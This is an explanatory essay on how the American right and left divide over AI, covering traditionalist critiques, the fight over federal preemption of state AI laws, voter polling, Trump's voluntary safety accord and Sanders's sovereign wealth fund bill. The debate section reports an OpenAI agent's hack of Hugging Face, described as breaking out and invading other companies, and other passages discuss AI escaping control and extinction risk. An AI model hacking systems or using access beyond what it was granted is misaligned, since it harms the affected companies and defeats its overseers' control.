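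By analogy, someone who asks a chatbot how to settle every quarrel may get good advice but never learn to make peace. This seems plausible, but it rests on one bakery and an analogy. Traditionalists haven't measured whether people who consult AI become worse at judging for themselves. People have always taken advice from priests and friends, often to their benefit, so the effect of consulting a chatbot depends largely on whether they use it to think a problem through or to avoid thinking about it.

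### Redesigned human beings

Brad Littlejohn, who also co-wrote the January 2025 statement, argues in WORLD's *The family and technology* that many modern technologies treat human nature as an obstacle or "a system to be hacked", and he would prefer tools that guard and heal it. Traditionalists point above all to reproduction. In The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*, Christine Rosen, who signed the statement, gives the example of Orchid Health, which sells genetic scans of embryos. She says the industry promises parents that such tests will eliminate things like obesity and autism. Swanson and Richards fear that gene editing could start "a eugenic arms race for perfect babies".

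Companies already sell embryo screening to parents, so this fear is more than speculation. AI's role is much less clear, because doctors were fertilising and testing embryos long before chatbots existed. If AI speeds up biological research, as Swanson and Richards expect, it would make redesigned children possible sooner without being the original cause. How much harm people see in embryo screening also depends on their beliefs about embryos. Someone who thinks a discarded embryo is a dead child will see a catastrophe already under way, while someone who doesn't may worry only about unequal access or about parents who demand too much of their children.

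### Boyle's alliance

Other conservatives think technology can rescue the family. Katherine Boyle, a mother and a partner at Marc Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, made that case in a speech in Washington on 24 February 2025. The Nerd Reich's *Tech Elites vs. Government*, a hostile newsletter article, quotes her central claim: "All of history is a war between the family and the state." She argued that authoritarian governments attack the family first because it is a rival source of loyalty. She added that industry then drew parents out of the home, and that wars strengthened states while destroying families. Boyle sees the family and the early internet as natural allies because the family is the most decentralised authority and decentralisation was also an ideal of the early internet.

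Her practical proposals include more work from home, which would let mothers earn money without leaving their children, and patient AI tutors for every child, which would make education cheaper. She also wants technology companies to help make large parts of the culture friendlier to families.

Remote work has the best evidence behind it, some of it from Boyle's critics. Hayden says that his IFS colleagues found higher fertility among married women who worked remotely. In *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here’s How to Survive*, the columnist Ross Douthat, who fears that digital life is eroding families and whole cultures, grants that remote work can be "a boon to family life". But couples who want children may seek out remote jobs, so the jobs may not be the cause of the higher fertility. Remote work also doesn't depend on AI, which may be better at replacing screen-based jobs than manual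 ones.

Boyle's case for AI tutors relies on the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that pupils with a personal tutor did far better than pupils in an ordinary class. Rosen objects that a bot is not the same as the human tutors Bloom studied. Both could be partly right, since a bot might teach fractions well without giving pupils an example of how an adult behaves.

Rosen also doubts that online businesses will support many mothers. Boyle praised Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, but its average seller makes less than $3,000 a year, and only 26 per cent of its shops are successful full-time businesses. Rosen accepts, however, that governments can hurt families, as they did by closing schools for too long during the pandemic. Boyle's case is most persuasive here, because a government with the power to decide which technologies are good for families might one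 day use it to promote an idea of the family that traditionalists reject. But Boyle blames government, while the chief opponents of remote work, her main example, have been employers, including Elon Musk.

Ehrett declared the alliance over after little more than a year. He argues that the administration adopted the technology industry's priorities, and that "Pro-family AI policy is, in practice, mostly off the table." He thinks the collapse was inevitable because the two sides disagreed about what a human being is.

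It may have had a simpler cause. Coalitions can survive deep philosophical differences, as in Boyle's own example of the business owners, social conservatives and foreign-policy hawks who worked together against communism for decades. The technology companies had more money than the traditionalists and better access to the White House, so they could get what they wanted without giving much in return. Some of Ehrett's evidence, such as online gambling and access to abortion pills, also has little to do with AI. And the technologists haven't given up. Mother Jones (2026) reported in April that Boyle, Peter Thiel and Trae Stephens of the weapons company Anduril were leading an effort to win over the sceptics on the religious right.

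### What each side means by "civilisation"

Askonas and Toscano call the family "the foundation of our civilizational order". They see civilisation as a way of life that parents hand on to their children, and that can decay even while the economy grows. Conservatives who favour technology usually use "civilisation" to mean a society's power to discover and build things.

Dean Ball told the National Conservatism conference in September 2025 that contemporary civilisation, which he dates from the scientific and industrial revolutions, "feels it has run out of ideas". In the speech, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional as *Coming in for a Landing* (2025), he argues that people have children when they expect the future to be worth living in, so they stop having them when their society stops making discoveries. Ball believes AI can restart discovery. By 2021 researchers had worked out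 about 185,000 protein structures, one at a time. That July, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for 350,000, and a year later the total had reached 200 million.

AlphaFold is good evidence that AI speeds up science, but the evidence that scientific discovery raises birth rates is much weaker. Palladium's *Industrial Civilization Needs a Biological Future* (2023) put China's fertility rate as low as 1.28 children per woman and South Korea's at 0.8, far below the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. Both countries have invented and built at great speed. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, an essay in the magazine Compact, Conti (2026) reports that the Chinese public is also considerably more favourable to AI than Americans are. China's low fertility is therefore evidence against the idea that optimism about technology produces large families.

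Palladium also holds that an industrial civilisation needs children to keep it running, so both sides want more births but disagree about how to get them. The Catholic economist Catherine Pakaluk told Reason (2025) that the "tech bros" would "just engineer full births", while traditionalists want lifelong marriage and as many children as come naturally. If artificial wombs brought the birth rate back to 2.1 children per woman, Ball's kind of civilisation would have the people it needs, but most traditionalists would consider this worse than a low birth rate. Traditionalists would see a devout farming people with large families and few new machines as a success, but by Ball's standards that society would be stagnant.

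The argument about China treats civilisation as national power. A country that falls behind in AI might be unable to defend itself, and a conquered people can't protect its traditions or its families. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, who run the data company Palantir, want the technology industry to serve the nation for such reasons. In their book *The Technological Republic*, as quoted in Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy*, they warn that a West without convictions risks being "adrift". Ehrett finds their goal appealing but notes that it also suits their business. He adds that the AI race, unlike the race to the Moon, has no defined finish line, so it can justify endless spending.

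Competition with China is a strong argument against a general halt to AI, but a weak one against most of what traditionalists ask for. Keeping AI companions away from children would not directly weaken the armed forces, although companies partly fund their most powerful models with revenue from consumer products. Swanson and Richards support protecting children and oppose a pause. They also fear that conflicting state laws would make America less competitive.

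### Extinction, and AI that works perfectly

The traditionalist view of human limits gives some support to fears that AI could cause human extinction. People who doubt that anyone can fully master nature have reason to doubt a company that promises to control a machine cleverer than its makers. Traditionalists also see each generation as a link between its ancestors and its descendants, so extinction would destroy everything the dead had handed down as well as everyone alive. Luke Nicastro takes the danger seriously in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (The American Conservative, September 2026). He cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and put the odds of human extinction above 10 per cent.

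But neither a belief in human limits nor the image-of-God argument shows how likely extinction is. Swanson and Richards hold much the same view of the person as Ehrett, yet they dismiss those who fear extinction as "secular doomers". They describe the feared machines as "sentient killer robots", though a machine wouldn't have to be sentient to escape control. They also object to the global rules that some people worried about AI want, because those rules would include Communist China. Douthat uses "age of extinction" to mean the disappearance of customs, institutions and peoples as digital substitutes replace real life, which could happen even if no AI disobeyed its makers.

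Conti argues that AI will destroy the American way of life "even if AI does not end life on earth". Humans used to be the only creatures with language, but now they share it with machines that imitate personality and emotion. He wants to end the pursuit of superintelligence and limit current systems that compete with human writers and artists. He sees Americans' distrust of AI as a sign that they still love liberty, though many may just be afraid of losing their jobs.

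If engineers solved the problem of control and AI did exactly what its users wanted, the AI safety camp would have achieved its main aim, but most of the harms that traditionalists fear would arrive sooner. AI companions would become more attractive, parents would have fewer reasons to keep a child away from an AI tutor, and employers could replace staff with less risk. Ehrett might welcome an extremely capable AI that worked only on cancer research and never spoke to the public, as technology with a humane purpose, while safety researchers would still want to know whether anyone could switch it off.

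## Why is the American right divided over regulating AI?

Many American conservatives distrust both the companies that build AI and the governments that would regulate them. They also disagree about whether the federal government or the states should do the regulating. A federal ban on state AI laws would spare companies much regulation, but it would take power away from states that Republicans govern. Republican leaders tried and failed twice in 2025 to get such a ban through Congress.

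### Three camps

In *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Nicastro (2026) sorts conservatives into Skeptics, techno-optimists and a pro-business middle. The Skeptics come mostly from the religious and populist parts of the right. They fear that AI will displace American workers, give vast power to an unaccountable elite, and harm children and local communities. Senator Josh Hawley has made opposition to AI a growing part of his political identity, but the camp also includes more conventional Republicans, such as Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. Skeptics want to limit the building of data centres and minors' access to chatbots. Nicastro finds them vaguest about jobs, probably because protecting workers from automation would require the kind of economic intervention Republicans usually oppose.

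The techno-optimists are the same group as the tech right. Nicastro's examples are Trump's former "AI czar" David Sacks, Marc Andreessen, and Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan. They expect enormous benefits from AI, or think the United States must build it quickly to stay ahead of China. They are the smallest camp, but they have the most money and the closest ties to the administration.

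Most elected Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, belong to the pro-business middle. They favour growth and dislike regulation but have no grand vision of AI, and they will accept small concessions, such as making data centres pay for their own electricity. INODS UNVEIL (2026), a Japanese site that reviewed Nicastro's article, points out that on this account both committed camps are minorities competing for the larger group between them. Cruz's bill with Brian Schatz, which would give parents control over children's chatbot accounts, is an example of what the middle may offer the Skeptics.

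The camps don't predict every position. Nicastro notes that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute about selling chips to China, though both think tanks are otherwise friendly to AI.

The split was already visible on 4 September 2025. Hawley told the National Conservatism conference that day that AI "threatens the common man's liberty". That evening, about two dozen technology leaders dined with Trump at the White House and took turns praising him. Brad Littlejohn, who described both events in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, pointed out that Hawley was denouncing an ideology and another speaker was denouncing a business model, and that someone can do either without denouncing the technology.

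A debate in Dallas on 9 September 2026 is a rough test of Nicastro's categories. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, defended AI against Joe Allen, an ally of Steve Bannon. Allen shared the Skeptics' fears about jobs and surveillance, but he expressed them in the language of the right's campaign against immigration. He called the data centre an "incubator for algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies". He was referring to an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. So Allen was also warning about loss of control, which Nicastro doesn't list among the Skeptics' main worries.

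Lonsdale replied that he was "obsessed with civil liberties" and that some of the hostility to AI and surveillance was a "psyop from the left", according to Gizmodo's *The Far-Right Pivots to Hating 'Algorithmic Immigrants'*. Neither answer used the techno-optimists' best arguments, which are about growth and competition with China. But the article is scornful of both men and may have left out Lonsdale's better moments.

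Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, thought Allen dominated. Gizmodo had no reporter there but judged from the applause that the audience moved towards Allen. A hard-right crowd at a private event is a poor guide to what Republicans in general think, and no speaker represented the middle camp, which has most of the party's votes in Congress.

### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans passed Trump's budget bill on 22 May 2025 with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate can pass budget bills by a simple majority, but only if the provisions concern federal money, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on grants.

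Accounts differ on how much money states would have risked by regulating AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the wording threatened all $42 billion of a programme to extend broadband. Her side's statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, also listed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the ban's opponents. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) lists the threat to these popular broadband grants among the reasons some Republican senators objected. Others thought their own states had valuable AI laws.

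Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the Republican governors' letter to Congress, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Her role shows a limit of Nicastro's map, which sorts people by how they feel about AI. Preemption also divides people by the office they hold, since a governor who likes AI may still refuse to give up the power to regulate it.

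Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed with Cruz over the last weekend of June to cut the ban to five years. She abandoned the deal that Monday, saying it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports. Blackburn, Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey then proposed an amendment to remove the ban, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

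Early on 1 July, the Senate adopted the amendment to remove the ban. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists recorded vote 363 as 99 to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the ban.

The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to strike the clause he had championed, presumably because it was certain to lose. The vote on the whole bill, later the same day, is a better guide to the balance of power. The bill passed by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. With Democrats united against the ban, a handful of Republicans was enough to defeat it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that these Republicans were worried about deepfakes, jobs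 and states' rights. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman who shared their view, wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now."

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, showed interest in adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That attempt failed too. Meanwhile, a draft executive order leaked that would have the administration challenge state laws directly.

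The draft caused a quarrel inside Trump's circle. INODS UNVEIL relays a CNN report that Mike Davis, a Trump ally who runs a conservative legal group, confronted Sacks in Vance's office that month and accused him of trying to push AI on the country without Congress. Trump then signed a version that gave something to both Davis and Sacks.

He signed it on 11 December as Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, Trump gives the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and asks his officials to draft a bill for Congress that would create one.

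The law firm Moore & Van Allen found that the leaked draft of the order had no exceptions to preemption, while the final version has some. INODS UNVEIL reports that they cover child protection and data centres. These exceptions apply to the law that Trump wants Congress to pass. Separately, according to Lawfare, a website about law and security, the task force is to sue over state laws that conflict with the order's goal of American dominance in AI. A governor with a child-safety law therefore had a promise about future legislation but a weaker assurance about lawsuits.

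An executive order can't repeal state laws. Congress can override them with a federal law, and judges can strike them down if they conflict with federal law or the Constitution. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has fought each federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Until a court rules or Congress acts, the order works mainly by making states worry about lawsuits and lost funds.

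### The search for a national law in 2026

Proposals for a federal law followed quickly. Andreessen's firm published one with nine "pillars", and Blackburn published another whose official name included the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Blackburn had killed the moratorium, but her proposal was consistent with what she said the night before the Senate voted on the moratorium. She wanted Congress to protect children and privacy first, and said that until it did, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

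In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan produced a House draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The House had voted for a ten-year preemption in 2025, and this time states would get some federal policy in exchange. But a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

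The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on 7 December, says the mixture of state laws will probably survive but a federal standard is possible. Republicans who supported preemption to get lighter rules may now be offered a stricter federal law than they wanted. Any national law will need either Trump's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

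### One national rule or fifty sets of rules?

Supporters of a single rule point out that companies sell the same AI model in every state. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more pending. Google can pay lawyers to help it comply with them all, but a company with ten employees may not be able to. Gage attributes this argument to Leading the Future, a political network that Andreessen helped fund, whose backers believe regulation entrenches established companies and helps China.

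A big state's rules can also affect people in other states. If building separate chatbots for California and Texas is too expensive, a company may follow California's rules everywhere, leaving Texans under laws that none of their elected representatives voted for. A conservative who cares about self-government could favour federal preemption for this reason alone.

The case for letting states regulate AI is strongest when there are no federal rules. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose son died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot, argued that without federal action, the moratorium on state AI laws would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) listed laws that such a ban would have blocked, including a Utah law that stops mental-health chatbots from showing users advertisements and laws that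 require AI companions to disclose that they aren't human.

States can also experiment. If Utah's rule works, other states can copy it, and if it fails, the damage is limited to Utah. This matters more for a new technology, because legislators don't yet know which rules will work. But while a state can test an age limit for chatbots on its own, it can do little about loss-of-control risk from a model that a company trains in another state, unless it regulates companies outside its borders.

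Conservatives can support either side of the debate over whether Congress should override state AI laws without giving up their principles, since free markets and states' rights are both old conservative causes. A Federalist Society symposium at Stanford hosted a debate on the question in April 2026. Stanford Law School's *Pillar 2* (2026) contrasts the case for uniform federal standards with a "federalist argument for cautious, reactive preemption", in which Congress would wait for conflicts between state laws before overriding any.

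One way to find out what someone wants is to ask whether they would still support preemption if the national rule were as strict as the strictest state's. Blackburn might say yes, if the national rule protected children. Many techno-optimists would probably say no, because they object to the amount of regulation as well as to having different rules in each state. A populist who praises states' rights may lose interest in them once Congress is ready to pass a strict national law.

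### What religious groups did

Religious conservatives took part in the preemption fight and worked on rules for chatbots. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) describes the Faith Family Technology network, which Michael Toscano of the IFS runs with Littlejohn. It holds weekly meetings of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders of many faiths.

Members of the network wrote and circulated letters against preemption. In November 2025, while Scalise was considering the defence bill, 43 faith leaders signed a letter asking Congress not to use it to override state AI laws. A separate coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals asked the House to rein in chatbots. Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez had written to Trump in May about AI that nobody can control, and Catholic bishops had sent Congress recommendations in June.

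The network also worked in private. Members were in contact with the team behind *War Room*, Bannon's podcast, which was a leading source of right-wing opposition to the moratorium. Some of these religious conservatives formed a working group that shaped the final text of the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill on AI companions, which later passed committee unanimously.

It is harder to tell how much the faith leaders influenced the fight over preemption. Much of Chow's evidence comes from members of the network and their allies, who have reason to rate its influence highly. Governors, attorneys general and bereaved parents were also lobbying against the moratorium, and the threat to broadband money gave senators a non-religious reason to oppose it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety non-profit, told Chow that faith leaders have "a real impact" because some members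 of Congress, especially on the right, are guided by their faith. This is plausible, but MacKenzie's group benefits from the leaders' support.

The leaders may also have spoken for fewer believers than they implied. Littlejohn said a growing number of conservative Christians were realising they disagreed with the administration's approach to AI. But Barna's surveys from about the same time found that practising Christians were more enthusiastic about AI than other Americans, though just as likely to call it a threat.

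### What voters think of preemption

The IFS polled voters on preemption twice with YouGov. In June 2025 it asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". In November it asked about adding such a measure to a military spending bill.

| | Oppose | Support | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters, June 2025 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
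| All voters, November 2025 | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Trump voters, November 2025 | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Harris voters, November 2025 | 70% | 14% | 16% |

The IFS reported in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* that Trump voters opposed the June proposal by more than 20 points. The gap was 18 points in November, but a sample of this size probably included fewer than 400 Trump voters, so the change could be sampling error.

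The IFS has a stake in the answers because it campaigns against preemption. Toscano, who co-wrote the June report, also helps to lead the network that lobbied against it. YouGov carried out the interviews, which gives some protection against bias, but the IFS interpreted the results generously. In *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, it claimed that "majorities across parties" rejected preemption, although only 43 per cent of Trump voters did, making them the largest group but not a majority.

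The wording probably raised opposition as well. Supporters of preemption say that a national standard would replace the state laws, but neither question mentioned one. The November question also let people object to putting an AI measure in a military bill, whatever they thought of the measure. The two polls show fairly clearly that few voters wanted to block state laws without replacing them, but they are much weaker evidence about a trade like the one Obernolte and Trahan proposed.

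In January 2026 the IFS published a larger survey of almost 6,200 people, with a national sample and extra interviews in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 62 per cent of voters nationally thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. About 80 per cent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children.

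In an experiment within the survey, each person read about one imaginary candidate, either a Republican or a Democrat, who held one position on AI, and then said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The researchers assigned party and position at random, so differences between the groups' answers come from the candidates and not from differences between the people who answered. However, Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are bad at predicting what would change their vote.

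Republican-leaning voters liked Republican candidates who would hold AI companies liable for harming children. On preemption their answers depended on where they lived. Nationally they were close to neutral. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024 they turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, and in the most Democratic states they favoured such candidates. (Elsewhere in the report, Toscano and Stone say only that blue-state candidates paid no penalty.)

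The most likely reason is that voters consider who would lose power. A Republican in Tennessee sees federal preemption of state AI laws as stopping a Republican legislature from protecting children, while a Republican in California sees it as stopping a Democratic legislature from imposing rules on everyone. Pew also found that Republicans gained confidence in federal regulation of AI after Trump replaced Biden. People's views about which level of government should act seem to depend a good deal on which party runs it.

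Toscano and Stone go too far when they conclude that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials", since their own results suggest that preemption may help Republicans in Democratic states. But the finding from strongly Republican states matters to Congress, because most Republican members hold safe seats, where the main threat is a primary challenge.

Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, which was independent of the IFS, supports part of this picture. Most Republicans in it thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, which confirms that Republican voters want more rules than the techno-optimists do. But Annenberg didn't ask whether states or Congress should write the rules, so the survey can't show that Republicans want state rules in particular.

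### Trump's position

According to Nicastro, techno-optimists hold "the commanding heights" of the Trump administration, though some of his interviewees thought Sacks's departure had left a gap. Trump has mostly sided with the techno-optimists. He wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that data centres produce "LIQUID GOLD", and accused Democrats of threatening to lose AI to China.

China is also his main reason for opposing a slowdown in AI. If American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, China would catch up, and the world would be no safer from whatever the Americans had feared. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but a weaker one against a pause that China also agreed to and that inspectors could check. It also depends on the leading country being able to control what it builds, which people worried about loss-of-control risk doubt. And it doesn't settle who should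 regulate, because a strict national law could slow companies down as much as strict state laws would.

Nicastro doesn't think Trump's views on AI are deeply rooted, and both camps are still trying to win him over. The American Conservative reports that more than 60 Trump allies made an appeal during a conservative backlash against the administration's AI policy. Data centres have also become a political danger for Republicans. In Heatmap News polls cited by INODS UNVEIL, the share of voters opposed to a new data centre nearby rose from 42 per cent in August 2025 to 75 per cent a year later.

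On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) announced a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", Trump's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and company board oversight among the accord's terms. The companies also promised protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, and he backed building data centres rapidly despite local opposition.

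Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord suits the techno-optimists, who don't have to slow down, and the pro-business middle, which can point to safeguards that cost little. Skeptics get less from it. Audits may help prevent an AI from escaping control, which Allen feared, but they do little for a truck driver worried about losing work. Because the accord is voluntary, it also can't override any state law.

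The administration may yet make the commitments binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering it. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

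## How do liberals and the left frame AI risk?

Liberals and people on the left mostly see AI as a problem of power. They ask who controls it, who profits from it and who is harmed by it, and few think voluntary promises from companies are enough. Many left-wing writers long dismissed loss-of-control risk as science fiction or marketing. But Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known politician on the American left, now wants to ban superintelligence.

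### Five complaints and their remedies

Software that learns from past decisions can learn the prejudices in them. AI ethics researchers made this complaint long before ChatGPT. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of "so-called AI" result from what people and companies do with automated systems. On this view, if a screening program turns away Black tenants, the landlord and the program's maker are to blame. The proposed remedy is to make companies disclose how their systems work and answer for the results. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, first introduced in 2024, would outlaw discriminatory algorithms in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters, and require independent audits.

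Bernie Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026), that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs within a decade. He wants workers to share the gains through a shorter week and higher pay. Unions have not agreed on a remedy, and their views seem to depend on whether the industry hires their members, replaces them or copies their work. Gage reports that the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring, while actors' and writers' unions are fighting for consent and payment when companies train AI on their members' work. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, has no single position.

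Others blame lost jobs and biased software on a few companies' ownership of the technology. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, call this concentration of power and wealth the most urgent risk from AI (the first author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator). They propose an "AI public option", meaning models that public institutions build and run and that private companies would have to match to win customers. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss language model, which they admit can't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That weakens the plan, since a model that few people choose puts little pressure on its rivals.

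Environmental objections centre on the electricity and water that data centres use. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on their energy use, which would let companies keep building as long as they paid. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop construction. The environment was only part of their purpose, because they also wanted to give the government time to require reviews of AI products, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

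The fifth complaint is about state surveillance. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) warned that technology executives had gained wider access to sensitive government data while the administration rolled back earlier AI rules. Since 2020, Markey and other Democrats have proposed barring federal agencies from using facial recognition unless Congress specifically allows it. This remedy limits the government's power, while most of the others expand its role. Liberals who fear both technology companies and state surveillance therefore have to be careful about which powers they give the federal government.

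### Public ownership of half the industry

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government owns. The fund would get its investments from a tax that companies pay in shares instead of cash. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, sets out how it would work:

1. A company qualifies once it takes in $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics.
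2. Within 90 days it owes the fund 50 per cent of its equity. The tax applies once to each company.
3. A company with other lines of business has to separate them from its AI business, and the public gets a stake only in the latter.
4. A commission of seven votes the public's shares. The president nominates its members from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate confirms them. No more than four may belong to one party, and there are seats for experts on labour, privacy and AI safety, among others.
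5. Each year the fund pays the Treasury 5 per cent of its market value, for direct payments to Americans and for purposes such as health care and housing.

Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A 5 per cent dividend would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million people. At first, the payments would use up the whole dividend and leave nothing for health care or housing.

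The $7 trillion also depends on much more than chatbot companies. People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank that defends the bill, estimates that the stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and a separated Gemini (Google's AI business) would be worth just over $1 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from companies that make chips or run data centres. If Congress narrowed the bill to the companies that people usually associate with AI, the annual payment might fall below $200.

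Sanders defends the bill by arguing that AI companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that other people produced, so the public helped to build AI and should share the wealth. But he told NPR that power over the companies mattered more than the $1,000. The public would have half the seats on each board, so its representatives could block a decision that would hurt people, but they would need support from at least one private director to make a company do something.

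People's Policy Project adds that an owner can act at once, while a regulator may wait years for a new law or rule. This is a good argument in the case of AI, which changes every few months. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, point out that governments across Europe and Asia own parts of large companies, including Volkswagen and Renault. The Trump administration has taken a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, though with little public debate.

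However, the payments could undermine the veto. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise its 5 per cent. Its stake would then fall below half in the first year and to about 30 per cent after ten years.

The main legal objection is that the bill would take private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that calling the seizure a tax doesn't make it constitutional, because otherwise the government could take half of anyone's house by calling that a tax too. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, replies that governments may collect taxes in goods. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells. But Sanders wants the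 shares for the control they would give over AI firms, whereas the shells gave Maryland no say in how anyone ran an oyster business.

Somin also thinks the argument about training data is too broad, since it would also apply to houses, cars and refrigerators, which rest on inherited knowledge too. Sanders could answer that AI companies copied specific people's writing. That distinction is fair, but it is a better argument for paying those writers than for paying everyone, and Somin suggests that courts should make the companies pay them.

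Sanders and Schneier share the senator's aims but fear that a government that owned half of Nvidia would have a conflict of interest. It would gain whenever Nvidia sold more chips, and it might weaken rules that limited those sales. They say Norway's dependence on its oil companies has held back its climate policy. People's Policy Project answers that publicly owned bodies pursue whatever goals officials give them, and that the Postal Service doesn't pursue profit. But the Postal Service doesn't send every voter a cheque, and once people relied on $1,000 a year, a politician who wanted to slow the industry down would have to justify smaller payments.

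Critics further left reject the plan for a similar reason. The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders’ AI “sovereign wealth fund”* (2026) calls it a bailout that would give the federal government an interest in propping up the companies' share prices. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue AI companies, but it doesn't stop Congress from using other money.

Some of the people Sanders is attacking support a milder form of public ownership. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked to meet him and said the public should own shares in AI companies, though not 50 per cent (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*). Trump called the general idea "very interesting". Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that such offers were a way to "buy off the public" with perhaps 5 per cent of profits. A small stake without votes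 would give the government a conflict of interest but no veto. Senator Josh Hawley would rather break the companies up than have "big government owning Big Tech", according to *Debatable*, an article on government stakes in AI.

### Regulators under a president they oppose

Trump would be the first to use any powers Congress created in 2026. People's Policy Project quotes the left-wing economist Dean Baker, who asked why any progressive would want to give Trump more power. Baker was referring to how Trump uses the government to enrich himself and to make private companies suppress criticism.

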